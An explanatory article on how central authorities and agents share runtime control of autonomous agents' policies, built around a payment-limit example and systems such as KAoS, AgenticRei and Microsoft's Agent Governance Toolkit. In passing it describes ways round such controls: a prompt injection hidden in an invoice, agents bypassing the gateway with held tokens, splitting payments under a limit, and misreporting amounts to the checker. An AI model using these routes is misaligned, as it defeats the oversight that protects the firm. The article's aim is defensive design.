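# Centralised and decentralised control of autonomous agents' policies at runtime

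## What a policy is and who can control it

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for someone without step-by-step instructions. Such agents pay invoices, answer customers, reconfigure networks and steer robots. The people responsible for them want to limit what they do and to change those limits without switching the agents off. They usually do this with policies, which are rules, separate from the agent's code, about what an agent may, must or must not do. Runtime is the period when agents are working, rather than being designed or trained. During runtime, a central authority can control all the policies, the agents can set and apply rules among themselves, or the authority and the agents can share control.

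The word "agent" has been used for quite different programs. In the network-management research of the 1990s, it meant an automated manager, which might back up files every night or disable an account after three failed logins. For researchers on multi-agent systems, such as Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, an agent is a goal-oriented program that pursues its tasks by communicating with other agents and acting on a shared environment. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, use the word in its current sense, for a system that takes a task in ordinary language and uses a language model to determine, as it runs, which actions to take, how many and in what order. Two runs on the same task can take different paths, so a designer has no single behaviour to check in advance, and more of the checking has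 to happen at runtime.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a complete mapping from states to actions, which fixes what the agent does in every situation it can be in. In *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues instead use the word for an "enforceable, well-specified constraint" on an action by some actor in some situation. Such a constraint narrows the agent's choice in some situations but doesn't apply in most. An agent can have both a learned mapping that selects its next action and a few rules about which selected actions it may carry out.

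Multi-agent researchers tend to call the rules norms, a word that also covers habits that emerge among agents without anyone writing them. Craven (2011), in *Policies, norms and actions*, observed that researchers who study policies and those who study norms have much in common but have interacted less than they might.

### A payment limit that changes at noon

Suppose a firm runs 100 payment agents that each make 6 payments an hour, for a total of 600. The treasury department limits each payment to $10,000, and every payment so far has been under that limit. One payment in ten exceeds $2,000. At noon the treasury department cuts the limit to $2,000.

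From then on, the agents together attempt about one payment a minute that the old rule permits but the new rule forbids. Each agent attempts one roughly every 100 minutes.

The change is to one number. The design work is in deciding where that number is stored, which component compares payments with it, what blocks a payment of $5,000, and who else can change the number.

### Four kinds of rule

*A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment* (Kagal, Finin and Joshi) presents Rei, a policy language for settings where people and devices come and go over wireless networks. Rei has four kinds of rule, which cover most of what later systems need.

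| Kind | Effect | Example from Rei | Example at the payment firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission (Rei's "right") | The agent may act | University employees may print | Agents may pay suppliers on the approved list |
| Prohibition | The agent may not act | Students may not use the faculty printer | No agent may send more than $2,000 in one payment |
| Obligation | The agent must act, usually once some condition holds | Employees must display their badges at work | An agent must pay an approved invoice by its due date |
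| Dispensation | An existing obligation no longer applies | John need not pay alimony once his former wife remarries | An agent need not pay a disputed invoice on time |

Permissions and prohibitions are both called authorisations. Unlike a prohibition, a dispensation doesn't forbid anything, so John may still pay if he likes. An obligation doesn't include permission to carry it out. *Management Policy Service for Distributed Systems* (Marriott, Sloman and Yialelis, 1995) required a separate authorisation for every action that an agent had a duty to perform. At one minute past noon, a payment agent with a $5,000 invoice due today therefore has a duty to pay it but no permission to do so.

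Obligations are also harder to enforce, because a component can block a forbidden payment but cannot as easily make an agent do something. In Rei, the program that interprets the rules works out which obligations an agent has met and which are outstanding, and the agent weighs the consequences of meeting or ignoring them.

In the notation of Marriott and colleagues, the treasury's new limit would look roughly like this:

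`limit A- @payment_agents { pay(amount) } bank_gateway when amount > 2000 ;`

The "A-" marks a negative authorisation, or prohibition. The rule then lists the agents it binds, the action, its target and the condition. The rule names a group rather than individual agents, so it applies to agents that join the group later without needing to be edited.

### From a proposed payment to a verdict

A rule has no effect until a system checks a particular action against it and acts on the result. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) assigns these two jobs to separate components. The policy enforcement point intercepts a proposed action, the policy decision point applies the policies to it and returns a decision, and the enforcement point carries out that decision. The scheme was designed for reserving bandwidth on network routers, but it applies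 directly to agents.

At the payment firm, an agent proposes to pay $5,000. The gateway to the bank, which is the enforcement point, holds the payment and sends the amount, the payee and the agent's identity to the decision point. The decision point compares the amount with the limit and returns a refusal. The gateway then drops the payment.

How much the decision point has to know depends on the rule. Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function

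π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent and its registered details, P the steps it has taken so far on the task, s\* the action it proposes, and Σ a record that covers all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the action would break the policy; for a plain limit it is always 0 or 1. A limit of $2,000 per payment, if it binds every agent alike, needs only s\*. A cap on what one agent spends in the course of a task needs P as well. A cap on what all 100 agents spend in a day needs Σ, and no agent can work that out from its own history. Some rules, in other words, need shared information wherever the decision takes place.

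One decision can also take effect in several places. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design in which a single component judges each action, and controls on the network, identities, devices and data enforce the decision together. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the component can pause it, escalate it to a person, modify it, defer it, roll it back afterwards, or narrow the agent's powers. In Tallam's test implementation, a decision took less than ten microseconds. If that holds in a full system, most of the delay from using a remote decision point will come from the network round trip.

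All of this assumes that the agent cannot bypass the enforcement point. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary when the agent consults the policies itself and could skip that step, and enforced when every action must pass through the check before it runs. If the payment agents hold the bank's credentials themselves, they can bypass the gateway, so their compliance is voluntary. An agent that can write and run its own code may find a way around the check that nobody anticipated, which Kaptein and colleagues leave as an open problem.

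### Why the rules sit outside the code

Sloman, at Imperial College London, argued in *Policy Driven Management for Distributed Systems* (1994) that if policy is separate from the program that interprets it, people can change what the program does by changing the policy, without reimplementing the program. Sloman's slides for a later talk, *Policy Agents*, describe the alternative. When a rule is part of an agent's code, an administrator has to edit the program, recompile it, stop the agent and load the new version to change the rule. Banks, transport operators and telephone companies run systems that they cannot stop for this. The payment firm would need 100 restarts in the middle of a working day to change one number.

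When the rule is stored outside the agents, the treasury can change the number in it while the agents keep running. Marriott and colleagues divide this kind of change into two steps. An administrator first distributes a policy to the components that will interpret it, and then enables it. Distribution can be slow and resource-intensive, but once a policy is in place, the administrator can switch it on or off quickly.

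A second advantage of policies is that they can regulate components without the components' consent or cooperation, as Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari stress in *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*. In one demonstration with KAoS, a policy system from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, operators declared an area off limits while robots were out working, and the robots drove round it on the way back.

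Agents built on language models have many of their rules in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. A prompt is outside the code, and anyone with access can rewrite it in seconds, but it has no enforcement point. Writing "Never pay more than $2,000" in a prompt makes a $5,000 payment less likely, but it does not block the payment if the model proposes it anyway. Checks that developers build into the agent's own process have a different weakness, according to Kaptein and colleagues, because nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent. So for an authority to be able to change a rule at runtime and rely on it, the rule must be outside the code and enforced by a check that the agent does not control.

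### Centralised in what respect?

A system can be centralised in some respects and decentralised in others. The IETF's *Policy Framework Architecture* (1999), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, lists four components that any policy system needs: an interface for defining and updating rules, a repository that stores them, a decision point and an enforcement point. The interface and the repository both serve whoever makes the rules, so there are three functions to consider. Making the rules, deciding how they apply and enforcing them can each be centralised or decentralised.

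| Question | A central answer | A decentralised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules? | The treasury sets one limit for everyone | The agents agree on limits among themselves |
| Who applies them to a case? | One server judges all 600 payments an hour | Each agent's machine keeps a copy of the limit and judges its own 6 |
| Who enforces the verdict? | A single gateway blocks payments | Each agent holds back its own payments |

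The answers to these questions can differ. For example, the treasury alone can set the limit while 100 separate machines apply it. A single question can also have more than one answer. In one configuration that Yavatkar and colleagues describe, a local decision point on the router makes a partial decision, then a remote one makes the final decision and can overrule the first. If the local decision is no, the router can stop there, but it still has to inform the remote decision point.

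The system of Marriott and colleagues combines central policy-making with decentralised enforcement. Administrators write all the rules in one policy service, which sends obligations to the agents and authorisations to the machines that host the files, printers and other things the agents act on. The agents interpret their obligations and act on them, while a security component on each machine checks the agents' actions and blocks those that are not authorised. The system handles the two kinds of rule separately because Sloman assumed that agents would carry out their obligations, but held that they could not be trusted to judge their own permissions.

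That reasoning has an exception in the successor language, Ponder. *The Ponder Policy Specification Language* (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of test engineers who must not disclose results to developers while testing is still going on. The developers would welcome the results, so they are poorly placed to enforce the rule, and it has to be enforced on the engineers' side. Similarly, a supplier will not refuse a payment because it exceeds the payer's limit, so the check belongs with the agent or between the agent and the bank.

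A system also needs rules about who may write its policies. Marriott and colleagues treat policies as objects that other policies protect. In one of their examples, a security administrator may write only policies that grant permissions, and only for listed groups of agents and targets. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) excludes agents from rule-making. An agent cannot modify the rules that evaluate it, and an attacker who had taken over an agent would still have to compromise two people to change them. However, an agent can still supply false facts to the decision point. If it reports a $9,000 payment as $1,900, a decision point that works correctly will approve it. The remedy in that design is to have another component confirm the decisive facts, or to have the decision point collect them itself.

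Sometimes no one is in a position to make rules for all the agents. Kampik and colleagues discuss one such case, the open web, where agents belong to different owners in different jurisdictions and no single body controls them.

### Handing out work is a different matter

Many multi-agent systems have a leader that divides a job and gives the pieces to other agents. This is central control of tasks, not policies. Sloman illustrates the difference with backups. A request to back up the staff's computers is a one-off command, whereas "The archiver must back up staff computers every night at 1 am" is a policy because it persists and someone can later change it to 3 am.

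The payment firm might have a dispatcher that assigns each invoice to whichever agent is free. The dispatcher has no power to raise the limit. The treasury sets it and plays no part in assigning invoices. Either could exist without the other. The agents could take invoices from a shared queue under a strict central limit, or follow a dispatcher's assignments under limits they had agreed among themselves.

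*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) builds a version of this distinction into a proposed economy of agents with many different owners. The agents decide what work to do and vote on its terms, such as budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. Humans set the terms on which the system judges the agents, including the minimum stake an agent must put up and the weights in its reputation score. Budgets and deadlines are rules too, so the agents do make policy, but not the policy used to evaluate them.

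The line between a policy and a single task is not perfectly sharp either. In Rei, an agent that accepts a request takes on an obligation, so every accepted task creates a small rule. That rule covers less than the treasury's limit does. An assignment ends once someone has paid the invoice, whereas the limit also applies to the next invoice, which has not yet arrived or been assigned.

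## Changing agents' rules from a central authority

When the treasury cuts the payment limit at noon, someone has to write the new rule, select the agents it binds, check it against the rules already in force and publish it. From then on, software has to intercept each proposed payment, apply the rule and record the decision. Eventually someone will withdraw the rule. The designer has to choose how each of these steps works.

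Two systems, KAoS and AgenticRei, illustrate most of the options. *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, by Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, describes KAoS as it stood in 2003, when it governed software agents in military and space projects. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, by Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), describes AgenticRei, a prototype that applies the Rei policy language to agents built on language models. Firms can also install a finished toolkit from Microsoft, which shares only some of their design choices.

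### Writing the rule and selecting the agents

An administrator can write a rule in a formal notation, like the one-line payment limit of Marriott and colleagues, or assemble it from a fixed vocabulary. KAoS supplies the vocabulary as an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. The basic ontology has about 80 classes and 40 properties for actions, actors, groups, places and policies, and developers add terms for their own application. The administrator picks terms in a graphical tool, which generates the formal rule. For the noon change, the treasury would pick "payment" as the action, "payment agents" as the actors and "more than $2,000" as a restriction on the amount.

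This spares the administrator from dealing with the notation and, more importantly, lets software reason about the terms. In one AgenticRei example, a rule forbids agents to read protected health information. The ontology classifies genetic test results and treatment plans as protected health information, so the rule covers both without naming them. The rule also covers any new kind of record that a hospital later adds to that class. If the rule used a plain list of record types instead, a new type would be unprotected until someone added it to the list.

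The drawback is that anyone who can edit the ontology can change the policy. Joshi and colleagues accept this and treat an extension of the ontology as a policy update. At the payment firm, someone could exempt refunds from the limit without changing a rule by moving them out of the class "payment", so the ontology needs the same protection as the rules. Writing such rules also requires people who know both governance and formal logic, which Joshi and colleagues regard as a barrier to adoption. They suggest that a language model could draft the rules from ordinary language and that the drafts could then be formally verified.

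The administrator also has to specify which agents the rule binds. A KAoS rule can apply to one agent, a class of agents, a group, or whichever agents are running in a given place or computing environment. The administrator can define a group by listing its members or by naming something they have in common, such as a shared goal or their present location. With a list, the administrator knows exactly which agents are bound, but someone has to keep it up to date. If the group is defined by a shared property, its membership changes as the agents' state changes. For example, an agent that moves to another machine comes under that machine's rules when it arrives, provided the system keeps track of where agents are.

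Groups in KAoS can contain other groups, and an agent can belong to several at once if policy allows. That suits real organisations, where a payment agent might answer to both the treasury and a regional office. But two authorities can then give the same agent incompatible rules.

### Checking and publishing

Before a new rule takes effect, KAoS checks it for contradictions with the rules already in force. It uses a theorem prover, software that derives logical consequences, to find cases where one rule permits what another forbids, one imposes a duty that another waives, or one requires what another forbids.

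Bradshaw and colleagues give an example from a simulated military coalition. The headquarters of Arabello, a fictitious country, forbade its agents to send messages to anyone outside. Its administrators then wanted one intelligence agent to report enemy submarines to the coalition, and wrote a permission with a higher priority. KAoS detected the contradiction, left the permission alone and split the ban into three narrower ones:

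- No other Arabello agent could send messages outside.
- The intelligence agent could not write to anyone outside except the coalition.
- The intelligence agent could not send anything outside except the approved reports.

An administrator reviewed and approved this result before any changes reached the agents. The component that controlled the intelligence agent's messages then replaced the old ban with the permission and the two bans that concerned that agent. The components for all the other agents replaced the old ban with the new ban that concerned them.

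Checking rules for contradictions in advance lets people see them before they affect any work and leaves less for the local components to do, but it takes time. On a 1.2 GHz computer of that period, KAoS resolved conflicts in a fraction of a second, but loading each new rule into the theorem prover took about ten times as long, for reasons its developers did not yet fully understand.

AgenticRei applies its priorities when an action comes up, and Joshi and colleagues say it still lacks a way to analyse the rules in advance. Their payments example shows why this would help. It forbids high-value payments, permits payments that a treasury officer has approved, and refuses anything that no rule permits. No rule in the example permits an ordinary payment, so on its own it would refuse a $500 invoice. Running a few sample payments through the rules before publishing them would reveal the problem.

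An easier check is to compare the new version with the old one. Microsoft's toolkit lists the differences between two policies field by field, and a firm can automatically test whether the new policy is stricter. However, Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), defines "stricter" loosely. It counts the text patterns each policy blocks without comparing them, and it leaves out the list of tools the agent may use. A new version could give an agent access to the bank gateway and still pass as stricter, as long as some other setting was tighter.

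To publish a rule, the authority has to get it from the central store to the components that apply it. In KAoS, a central directory service sends each rule to the local components, called guards, that control the types of agent the rule covers. Each guard then activates enforcers, which control particular kinds of action. Guards are the same on every platform, but developers usually have to build enforcers for each platform.

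Agents keep acting while new rules load, so the designer has to decide which rules apply in the meantime and what happens if loading fails. According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the toolkit briefly locks out other readers, clears the old rules, loads every file in the policy folder and releases the lock. This prevents any payment from being checked against a mixture of old and new rules. In Cisco's DefenseClaw, according to *Hot reload*, if a reload fails, the command returns an error and the component normally keeps applying the previous rules.

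Keeping the old rules when a new file fails to load prevents a spelling mistake from leaving the agents with no rules. But a treasury official could miss the error and believe the limit is $2,000 when it is still $10,000. Clearing the old rules first could leave the agents unrestricted, because Microsoft's evaluator allows everything when it has no rules loaded. The draft specification requires the evaluator to refuse actions if loading fails, but a firm should test this with a deliberately broken file before relying on it. A successful reload on one machine does not show that the other 99 have the new rules, since they may receive the change later.

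### Intercepting the action

The strongest place to intercept an action is the environment in which the agent runs, such as the operating system or a virtual machine. Bradshaw and colleagues prefer it because it works on any program, however its developer wrote it. Their own virtual machine could also limit the amount and rate of an agent's processor, disk and network use. Where they could not control the environment, they extended the agent platform. On one platform, developers had to replace a single reference in their code to bring an agent under KAoS. Agents without this change could still run, but typically with very limited permissions.

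An authority that controls the environment can also govern the agents' life cycle. In 2012, Bunch, Bradshaw and colleagues described Luna, an agent framework that used KAoS rules to control who could start, pause and stop agents. They stated that policy did not cover actions an agent took on itself. A rule on stopping agents would therefore bind a supervisor or another agent, but not an agent that stopped itself. If the payment firm needs its agents to finish any transfer they begin, it would have to ensure this another way.

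AgenticRei intercepts actions in middleware, the code that an agent framework runs after the model chooses an action and before the action is carried out. Joshi and colleagues call this step "extract". AgenticRei catches tool calls and messages to other agents after the framework confirms that the call has a valid form. It then reduces the call to a subject, an action and a resource, for example payment agent 17, "execute payment" and a particular transaction. It also collects any credentials sent with the request and discards those from issuers that the policy does not trust.

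The rules apply to this extract, so a mistake in it produces a wrong verdict. In the payments example, the ban on high-value payments depends on the type the extractor assigns to each transaction. If the extractor labels a $50,000 payment as ordinary, the ban doesn't apply.

A designer also has to decide how often an agent consults the rules. An agent could load its limits when it starts and check its own actions against them, which is fast but means it misses later changes. An agent that started at nine would still be applying the $10,000 limit in the afternoon. Joshi and colleagues cite a joint advisory from American and allied cybersecurity agencies that recommends evaluating policy at every call instead.

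Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* points out that general-purpose policy engines don't define when to consult them during an agent's work, what information to collect or how to carry out the verdict. Developers have filled this gap differently for each framework, and the specification is Microsoft's attempt to replace those solutions with one portable format.

### Applying the verdict

AgenticRei next evaluates the extract against the loaded rules and returns one of three verdicts: permit, prohibit or default-deny. Default-deny covers actions that no rule permits, and any timeout or internal error. The middleware then either runs the call or sends the agent a message reporting the violation. The language model has no part in this decision, though it can read the message and try something else.

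Joshi and colleagues ran the rule engine on the same computer as the rest of the prototype. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds from end to end, including the search for any obligations. The engine took less than one millisecond of that, and communication between the two programs took the rest. At the payment firm, 600 decisions an hour would take less than six seconds in total. These measurements are preliminary, and running the engine on another machine would add network delay.

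They also leave out the verification of cryptographic signatures, because the prototype only simulates the checking of credentials. It compares the issuer's name with the names in the policy, so a forged credential with the treasury's name on it would pass. A real check would add a little time. Verifying one signature takes 1 to 3 milliseconds, according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. Joshi and colleagues are still working on connecting AgenticRei to the frameworks that firms use in production.

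A verdict that permits an action can also impose an obligation. In one example, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the chief information security officer. The duty is part of the permission and arises from it. Joshi and colleagues contrast this with Rego and Cedar, two widely used policy languages that have no construct for obligations. In those languages, the policy writer has to write a separate rule that checks for the notification and connect it to the permission by hand.

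The payments example combines several kinds of rule. An agent may not make a high-value payment without approval from the treasury. With approval, the payment goes ahead, and the agent must file a report with the US financial crimes authority within 15 days. A dispensation releases the agent from reporting when the payee belongs to a legally exempt class.

AgenticRei registers the obligation to file the report, along with its deadline, before it returns the payment's result to the agent, and it adds a description of the obligation to that result. If the obligation is still unmet when the deadline passes, the system raises an alert. It can therefore guarantee that the obligation exists and that someone hears about a failure, but not that the agent files the report. It also does not specify what counts as proof of filing, though Joshi and colleagues plan to accept a signed receipt from the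 authority that receives the report.

In 2003, KAoS enforcers could only monitor most obligations and respond when an agent failed to meet them. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of an agent that must report its status to a supervisor every five minutes. If no report arrives, an enforcer can try to find and fix the fault, or it can reduce the agent's permissions. A component called an enabler can instead query the agent's status and send the report itself. An enabler is more reliable than a reminder for simple duties, such as a status report or a standard form, but it would be little use for a duty that takes judgement, such as explaining a disputed payment to a supplier.

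### Recording decisions and rule changes

If a supplier complains about a payment that the gateway refused at 12:05, the firm needs to know which limit was in force on that machine then. For each decision, AgenticRei records the rule that matched, the time the check took, the issuers of any credentials and a hash of the loaded rules. A hash is a short code computed from the text of the files, and changing $10,000 to $2,000 produces a different one. An auditor can identify the version in force by comparing the recorded hash with those of the stored versions. The firm has to keep every old version because the hash doesn't contain the rules themselves.

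Logging more detail makes a decision easier to reconstruct but reduces privacy. AgenticRei logs the names of the attributes it considered but not their values, so its log would not show that the payment was for $5,000. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a decision in full would also require storing the request. Microsoft's draft specification requires a copy of the information behind each decision, so the firm would have to protect the payees and amounts in its log.

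Someone might also alter the log. AgenticRei only adds entries to its log, but it cannot show whether an intruder has changed them. Microsoft's toolkit links its entries with hashes so that tampering can be detected (Siddique, 2026, *Governance at the Speed of Agents*). Neither log shows whether a payment arrived. Microsoft states that its log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

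The log should also cover changes to the rules. Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern in financial firms where staff gradually raise an agent's limits and relax its confirmation requirements. The agent ends up with wide powers under controls designed for a cautious trial, without anyone having decided that it should. When the limit is a rule with an owner, someone has to make each increase as a policy change, and auditors can find it.

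### Withdrawing a rule or stopping an agent

Withdrawing a rule can require restoring other rules that the system changed to accommodate it. In the Arabello example, deleting the intelligence agent's permission should bring back the full ban on outside messages, but KAoS has replaced that ban with three narrower ones. It therefore links each narrower ban to the original so that it can recover the original. If a system edited rules in place without keeping the originals, the administrator would have to work out what the ban used to be.

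In an emergency, it may be quicker to switch off a capability than to rewrite rules. AWS recommends doing this at a gateway, where an administrator can turn off an agent's access to one tool without redeploying the agent, and the rest of the agent keeps working. AWS also advises designers to prepare a fallback for each capability and to tell users when a capability is unavailable, since they may otherwise not know what the agent can still do.

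An agent may still be able to act after its permission is withdrawn. Microsoft warns that its toolkit does not track the keys and access tokens an agent holds, or revoke them when a task ends. If the treasury withdraws permission to pay but the agent still has a valid token for the bank, the agent can still pay by any route that avoids the check. The toolkit checks an agent's request to subscribe to a data stream, but not the messages that arrive afterwards. To withdraw access completely, the firm also has to cancel the tokens and close the connections.

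As a last resort, the central authority can stop the agents. Luna's rules could stop chosen agents, whereas Siddique describes a switch in Microsoft's toolkit that suspends all of them when spending passes a threshold. The switch is simpler to use under pressure, but at the payment firm it would also halt the 540 payments an hour that are within the new limit.

### External rules and prompt instructions

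The treasury could also make its noon change by editing the agents' prompts. This needs no ontology, extractor or policy engine, and it can cover instructions that are hard to write as formal rules, such as "Query any invoice that looks unusual." Editing the prompts also affects how the agents plan, so a payment agent that knows the limit might ask for approval early instead of preparing a payment that the gateway will refuse.

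A prompt cannot guarantee that the model will comply. A2AS, an industry security framework, implements its policies mainly by adding them to the text the model reads. Joshi and colleagues report that its developers acknowledge that variations in the model's reasoning can lead it to misread a policy or follow only part of it. In a test by Microsoft, more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, and Microsoft's *Securing MCP* concludes that nobody should treat instruction-following alone as a security boundary. Microsoft is promoting the alternative to relying on instruction-following, and the failure rate will differ between models and attacks.

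The difference between a limit in the prompt and one enforced externally is clearest when someone attacks the agent. An invoice might contain hidden text that tells the agent to ignore its limit and pay $50,000 at once. If the limit is only in the prompt, the model may follow either the limit or the hidden text. With an external rule, the attack may still lead the agent to attempt the payment, but the gateway refuses it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to access control in an operating system, which can't stop a user from being tricked into running a malicious program but limits what the program can do.

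External rules also have gaps. A rule is guaranteed to block a forbidden action only if every route to that action passes through the check and the check has the right facts. It still allows permitted actions that are unwise, and most systems don't detect when several permitted actions add up to something harmful. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that may read a database and post messages, and can therefore publish the customer list. At the payment firm, an agent could split a $5,000 invoice into two payments of $2,000 and one of $1,000, all of which the new limit allows. Explaining the limit's purpose in the prompt might discourage this, but only a rule that checks the agent's earlier payments could block it.

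So there is good reason to use both the prompt and the external rule, with the external rule covering anything the firm must be able to rely on. The two copies must then match. If the treasury lowers only the external limit, the agents will waste effort on payments that the gateway refuses. If it later raises only the external limit, the agents may hold back payments that are now allowed, and the gateway's log will show no refusals to explain why. Generating the prompt's sentence from the external rule would avoid both problems.

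### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software on 2 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). The toolkit attaches to the extension points of existing agent frameworks, such as LangChain and CrewAI, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. The project's front page, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes it as a public preview that may change in ways that break existing installations.

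In the format that Microsoft's *Policy Engine* sets out, the treasury's limit would look like this:

```yaml
- name: payment-limit
  condition:
    field: amount
    operator: gt
    value: 2000
  action: deny
  priority: 100
  message: Payment exceeds the $2,000 limit
```

An administrator makes the noon change by editing the value and reloading the folder. The engine checks the rules in order of priority and applies the first one that matches.

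The rule works only if the engine receives a field called "amount". Under the draft specification, a condition on a missing field counts as false, so the denial would not apply. The toolkit's standard policy middleware supplies the agent's name, the message, the time and a few other details, but no amount. A firm that installed the toolkit, wrote this rule and allowed anything no rule forbids would have no limit. The firm itself has to pass the amount to the engine and test the rule with a payment that should fail.

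The specification also addresses who may change which rules. A firm can put rule files at several levels of a folder tree, with general rules at the top and local ones below. A lower file cannot override a denial in the top file by reusing the rule's name, but it can declare that it inherits nothing, and the engine then ignores every file above it. Anyone who can write to the lower folder can therefore remove the treasury's limit for the actions that folder covers. Joshi and colleagues say that letting a local authority add to central rules but not escape them is an unsolved problem for their own system too.

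#### Where the check runs

Siddique cites as an advantage that the checks run in the same process as the agent, with no separate program to install. Microsoft reports that evaluating a policy takes under 0.1 milliseconds, while a governed message between agents on different machines takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly because of signatures and the network. According to the draft specification, however, a compromised agent that shares a process with the check could tamper with the information the check relies on. For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends a separate process or signed information.

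The toolkit can run as a sidecar, a separate process beside the agent. The sidecar currently does not intercept tool calls itself, so either the agent or the software that coordinates it has to submit each call. If the agent does this, compliance is voluntary in the sense of Kaptein and colleagues, so a firm that wants enforcement must give the job to software the agent doesn't control.

#### Limits on a group of agents

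A limit on each payment doesn't cap the total, so all 100 agents could stay under $2,000 a payment while the firm spends far more than it intended. Microsoft's *Multi-Agent Collective Policies* describes a second check that runs after the check on the individual agent, and an action must pass both. The second check computes one of four figures from all the agents' recent actions, over a period that the administrator sets.

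| Figure | What it measures | Possible use at the payment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Number of matching actions | At most 15 payments a minute |
| Sum | Total of a numeric field | At most $500,000 an hour |
| Maximum | Highest value of a field | An alert if any payment exceeds $1,900 |
| Distinct agents | Number of different agents that acted | At most 20 agents paying in any one minute |

When the figure reaches its limit, the toolkit can deny the action or allow it and log an alert. An administrator can start with alerts to see how often a limit would apply, and switch to denial later. A third setting is meant to slow the agents down, but the toolkit currently treats it as a denial.

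These limits can be inexact. Microsoft's example allows a maximum of three transfers a minute, but its printed output shows the third transfer being refused. In Siddique's example, three agents with a joint limit of 100 calls report 40, 35 and 30 calls. The engine adds these up to 105 and intervenes, but only after the agents have made all the calls.

A limit on total spending has the same weakness. The check receives the agent, the action and the tool, but not the amount of the proposed payment, and the toolkit records a payment only after it goes through. If the agents have spent $499,000 of their $500,000, a $2,000 payment will still pass and take them over the limit. If ten agents each propose $2,000 at once, all ten payments may pass before the toolkit records any of them, bringing the total to $519,000. To keep a strict cap, the firm would have to reserve each amount before the payment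 goes out, or set the limit far enough below the cap to allow for the overshoot.

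## Getting a rule change to every running agent

At noon the treasury saves the new $2,000 limit in its central store. Whether that limit applies to a payment one minute later depends on where the payment is checked. If the agent's machine sends each payment to the treasury's server to be checked, the new limit applies. If the machine uses its own copy of the rules, that copy may still have the old $10,000 limit.

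Network engineers faced this choice around 2000, when they needed to control how routers shared out bandwidth. *The COPS (Common Open Policy Service) Protocol* (Durham, Boyle and colleagues, 2000) describes a protocol in which a router sends each request for bandwidth to a policy server and waits for the decision. *COPS Usage for Policy Provisioning (COPS-PR)* (Chan, Seligson and colleagues, 2001) extends it so that the server can install rules on the router in advance. Chan and colleagues call the first method "outsourcing" and the second "provisioning".

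### Asking the centre or keeping a copy

With outsourcing, the server holds the only copy of the limit, so a change applies to the next decision it makes. But every payment waits for a network round trip, and no decision arrives when the link is down. Durham and colleagues therefore let a disconnected router make its own decisions and reuse earlier ones from the server "for some limited amount of time". After reconnecting, the router has to report what it admitted while disconnected.

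With provisioning, a router connects to its server when it starts and reports its hardware and software. The server sends every rule relevant to that device, and the router makes policy decisions locally from then on. When a rule changes, the server sends only the change, without waiting for a request. Only one server controls a given area of policy on a router, and nobody can change those rules from the router's console while the connection lasts.

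| | Outsourcing | Provisioning |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for each payment | A network round trip and the check | The check alone |
| Delay for a rule change | None once the central store has it | Until each copy is updated |
| Messages at the payment firm | 600 queries an hour | 1,200 an hour if 100 machines look for updates every 5 minutes, or 100 per change if the server sends updates itself |
| When the link fails | No verdict, unless the machine can decide locally | Decisions continue under the last copy received |

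Provisioning often reduces traffic, but each payment agent makes only 6 payments an hour, so polling for updates every five minutes takes twice as many messages as outsourcing each payment decision. If each agent made 600 payments an hour, outsourcing would need 60,000 queries an hour across all the agents, while polling would still need only 1,200.

A firm can use both. Goujon, in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, allows half a second for central authorisation, which is too slow for industrial processes that need an answer within 50 milliseconds. These figures are design targets, not measurements. In those processes, the centre would approve limits in advance and a local component would check that agents stay within them, while the most critical actions would still go to the centre. At the payment firm, the machines could judge payments up to $2,000 themselves and ask the server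 about larger ones. The server would receive about 60 queries an hour, and the noon change would take effect at once, because every payment it affects already goes to the server. A later cut to $1,000 would have to reach the local copies.

### What a stale policy costs

A stale policy is a version that an agent still follows after the authority has replaced it. Suppose the 100 machines look for new rules every five minutes, at staggered times. A machine that looked just before noon will use the old limit for almost five minutes, and one that is about to look will use it for a few seconds. The average lag is 2.5 minutes. Each agent makes 0.1 payments a minute, so

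payments decided under the old limit = 100 agents × 0.1 per minute × 2.5 minutes = 25

One payment in ten exceeds $2,000, so about 2.5 of the 25 break the new limit.

More frequent polling reduces the lag and the expected number of breaches in proportion. In an example from the documentation of Open Policy Agent, a policy engine that runs beside the programs it governs, the engine checks for a signed bundle of rules every 10 to 20 seconds. At that rate, the average lag would be about 8 seconds, the firm could expect one breach for every eight changes of this kind, and the 100 machines would send 24,000 requests an hour. The engine can also use long polling, in which the server holds a request open until it has something new. Bundle size also matters. Styra, which sells management software for the engine, warns that each full download makes the engine erase and overwrite all its rules and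 data, and offers smaller updates that contain only changes to the data.

A broken link can do more harm than polling. Suppose five agents lose contact with the policy server from noon until one o'clock but can still reach the bank. They would make 30 payments in that hour. Stopping the agents would delay all 30, including about 27 that the new limit allows. Letting them continue under the old limit would let through about 3 payments that breach the new one. If the treasury cut the limit because of a fraud in progress, those three payments could lose the firm almost $30,000. If it only wanted tighter control of cash, 27 late payments are probably worse than three breaches.

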